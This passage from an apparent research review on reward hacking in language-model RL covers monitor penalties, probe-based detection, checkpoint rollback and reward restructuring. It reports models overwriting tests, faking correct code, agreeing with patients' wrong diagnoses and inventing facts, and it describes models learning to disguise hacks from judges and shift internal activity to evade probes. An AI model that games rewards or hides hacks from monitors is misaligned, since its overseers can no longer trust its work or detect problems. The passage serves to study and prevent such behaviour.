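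Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate the work in *Beneficial Trait RL*, with mixed results. They used open models and training tasks because OpenAI had not released the details of its own. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. The model then had better trait scores in subject areas left out of training, did better on other alignment tests, and was more resistant to harmful persona prompts. The effects were much weaker on two other models. They suspect that their data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. Their summary of the successful replication does not mention results for harmful fine-tuning, which matter most for relearning.

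### Preventing the habit during RL

A developer who catches hacking as it emerges may be able to stop the habit from forming. One way is to run a monitor during RL and penalize the answers it flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* gives a useful calculation for a coding task. Code earns 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, so a successful hack earns 3.5. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time, a flagged answer loses 3 points, and honest attempts succeed 35% of the time. The average rewards are then

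hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work earns a higher average reward than hacking. But if the problems are so hard that only 10% of honest attempts succeed, the average reward for honest work falls to 0.5, and hacking earns more despite the monitor. So a monitor that works on easier problems can fail on harder ones.

Straightforward monitors mostly failed to stop Qwen3-4B from hacking. Simulated monitors with random mistakes worked better than real ones of similar accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to exploit. Under a real judge, the model learned to make its hacks look more innocent, and the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%.

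Better designs helped in two other environments. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, improved monitors reduced such agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, a better judge cut the rate of made-up facts by 86 percentage points, but a probe of the model's internal activity cut it by only 9.

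Using probes to prevent reward hacking has a drawback on the indirect reading. When the researchers penalized answers that a probe flagged, the model's internal activity shifted so that the probe no longer recognized the hacks. The activity also shifted in some runs where hacking never took over. A developer could therefore end up with a model that looks honest and a probe that is less reliable for inspecting it. Discarding the flagged answers instead of penalizing them avoided the shift, although the model could still use hacks that the probe already missed.

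Some methods do not need a judge to flag hacks. Wu and Tang found that scaling down the reward for answers that scored high on their shortcut direction worked better than subtracting a fixed penalty, because scaling removes more reward from hacks that earn more. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a training constraint that suppressed test-overwriting under every system prompt the researchers tried, while keeping RL's accuracy gains. Without the constraint, the hack rate reached 49.8% under the prompt used in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares three kinds of intervention, two of which depend on detecting hacks first. The best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant rise in hacking, although imperfect monitoring remained a challenge.

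The monitor experiments did not test relearning. A suitable test would remove the monitor, leave the loophole open and count the training steps until hacking appears. If hacking appears about as quickly as in a model that never trained with the monitor, the monitor protected the model only while it was running. That may be enough for a developer who will always use the monitor, but not for one who plans to offer a fine-tuning service.

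### Going back to an earlier version

Instead of correcting a model, a developer can return to a version saved before it learned to hack. On the indirect reading, the advantage over any correction is that the saved version cannot contain a disposition that formed later, so the developer doesn't have to infer its absence from relearning speed.

Beigi and colleagues' experiment suggests that returning to an earlier version of the model can also be better on the direct reading. Their corrected model was 22 steps from the 25% threshold, no further than the original model at step 142, so returning to step 142 would not have increased T. But the version from step 100 was 64 steps from the threshold, and 49% of its programs were genuinely correct, which was the original model's peak and about the level that the correction later restored. Returning to that version would have given the developer a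 similarly skilled model with nearly three times the T, without any corrective training.

The discarded steps had taught the model little except hacking, so this case favors returning to an earlier checkpoint more than a typical commercial run would. When RL covers many tasks, the discarded steps may also contain weeks of useful learning. The developer should compare the cost of repeating that training with the excess risk of keeping the corrected model. If the excess risk is 10 units and going back costs 6 units more than correcting the model, going back is worthwhile unless the developer can reduce the excess risk below 6 by checking more often.

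A developer can also easily choose a saved version that is too recent. Some of Beigi and colleagues' saved versions rarely hacked but were close to doing so regularly, so a developer should measure T for several versions instead of taking the last one with a low hack rate. If the model learned to hack from SFT examples, even the version from the start of RL may be too recent.

Going back to an earlier version or correcting the model helps only briefly if the next training run has the same flaw. In the example above, the version from step 100 would be hacking regularly again 64 steps later. Repairing the environment also protects every later model that trains in it, so it should normally come first.

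The repair may need to change the structure of the reward, not just its size. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned separate rewards for correct answers and for desirable behavior. At step 1,302 its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. Changing the reward weights only moved the hack elsewhere. The proposed fix is to reward desirable behavior only when the answer is correct.

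Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and two good habits earn 0.3 each. A wrong answer that shows both habits earns 0.6. Halving the bonuses still leaves that answer with 0.3, but awarding them only for correct answers reduces its score to zero. This works only if the correctness check is reliable, since a model that can fake a correct answer would earn the bonuses too.

After repairing the environment, a developer should usually go back to a recent clean version of the model if one exists and little would be lost by repeating the training since then. Correcting the current model further makes more sense when no clean version exists or the discarded training would be expensive to repeat. It also makes sense when customers will train the model in environments the developer cannot repair, since even a clean earlier version might learn to hack there. In that case, the developer should compare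 the T of the corrected model with that of the earlier version under the training customers are likely to use.
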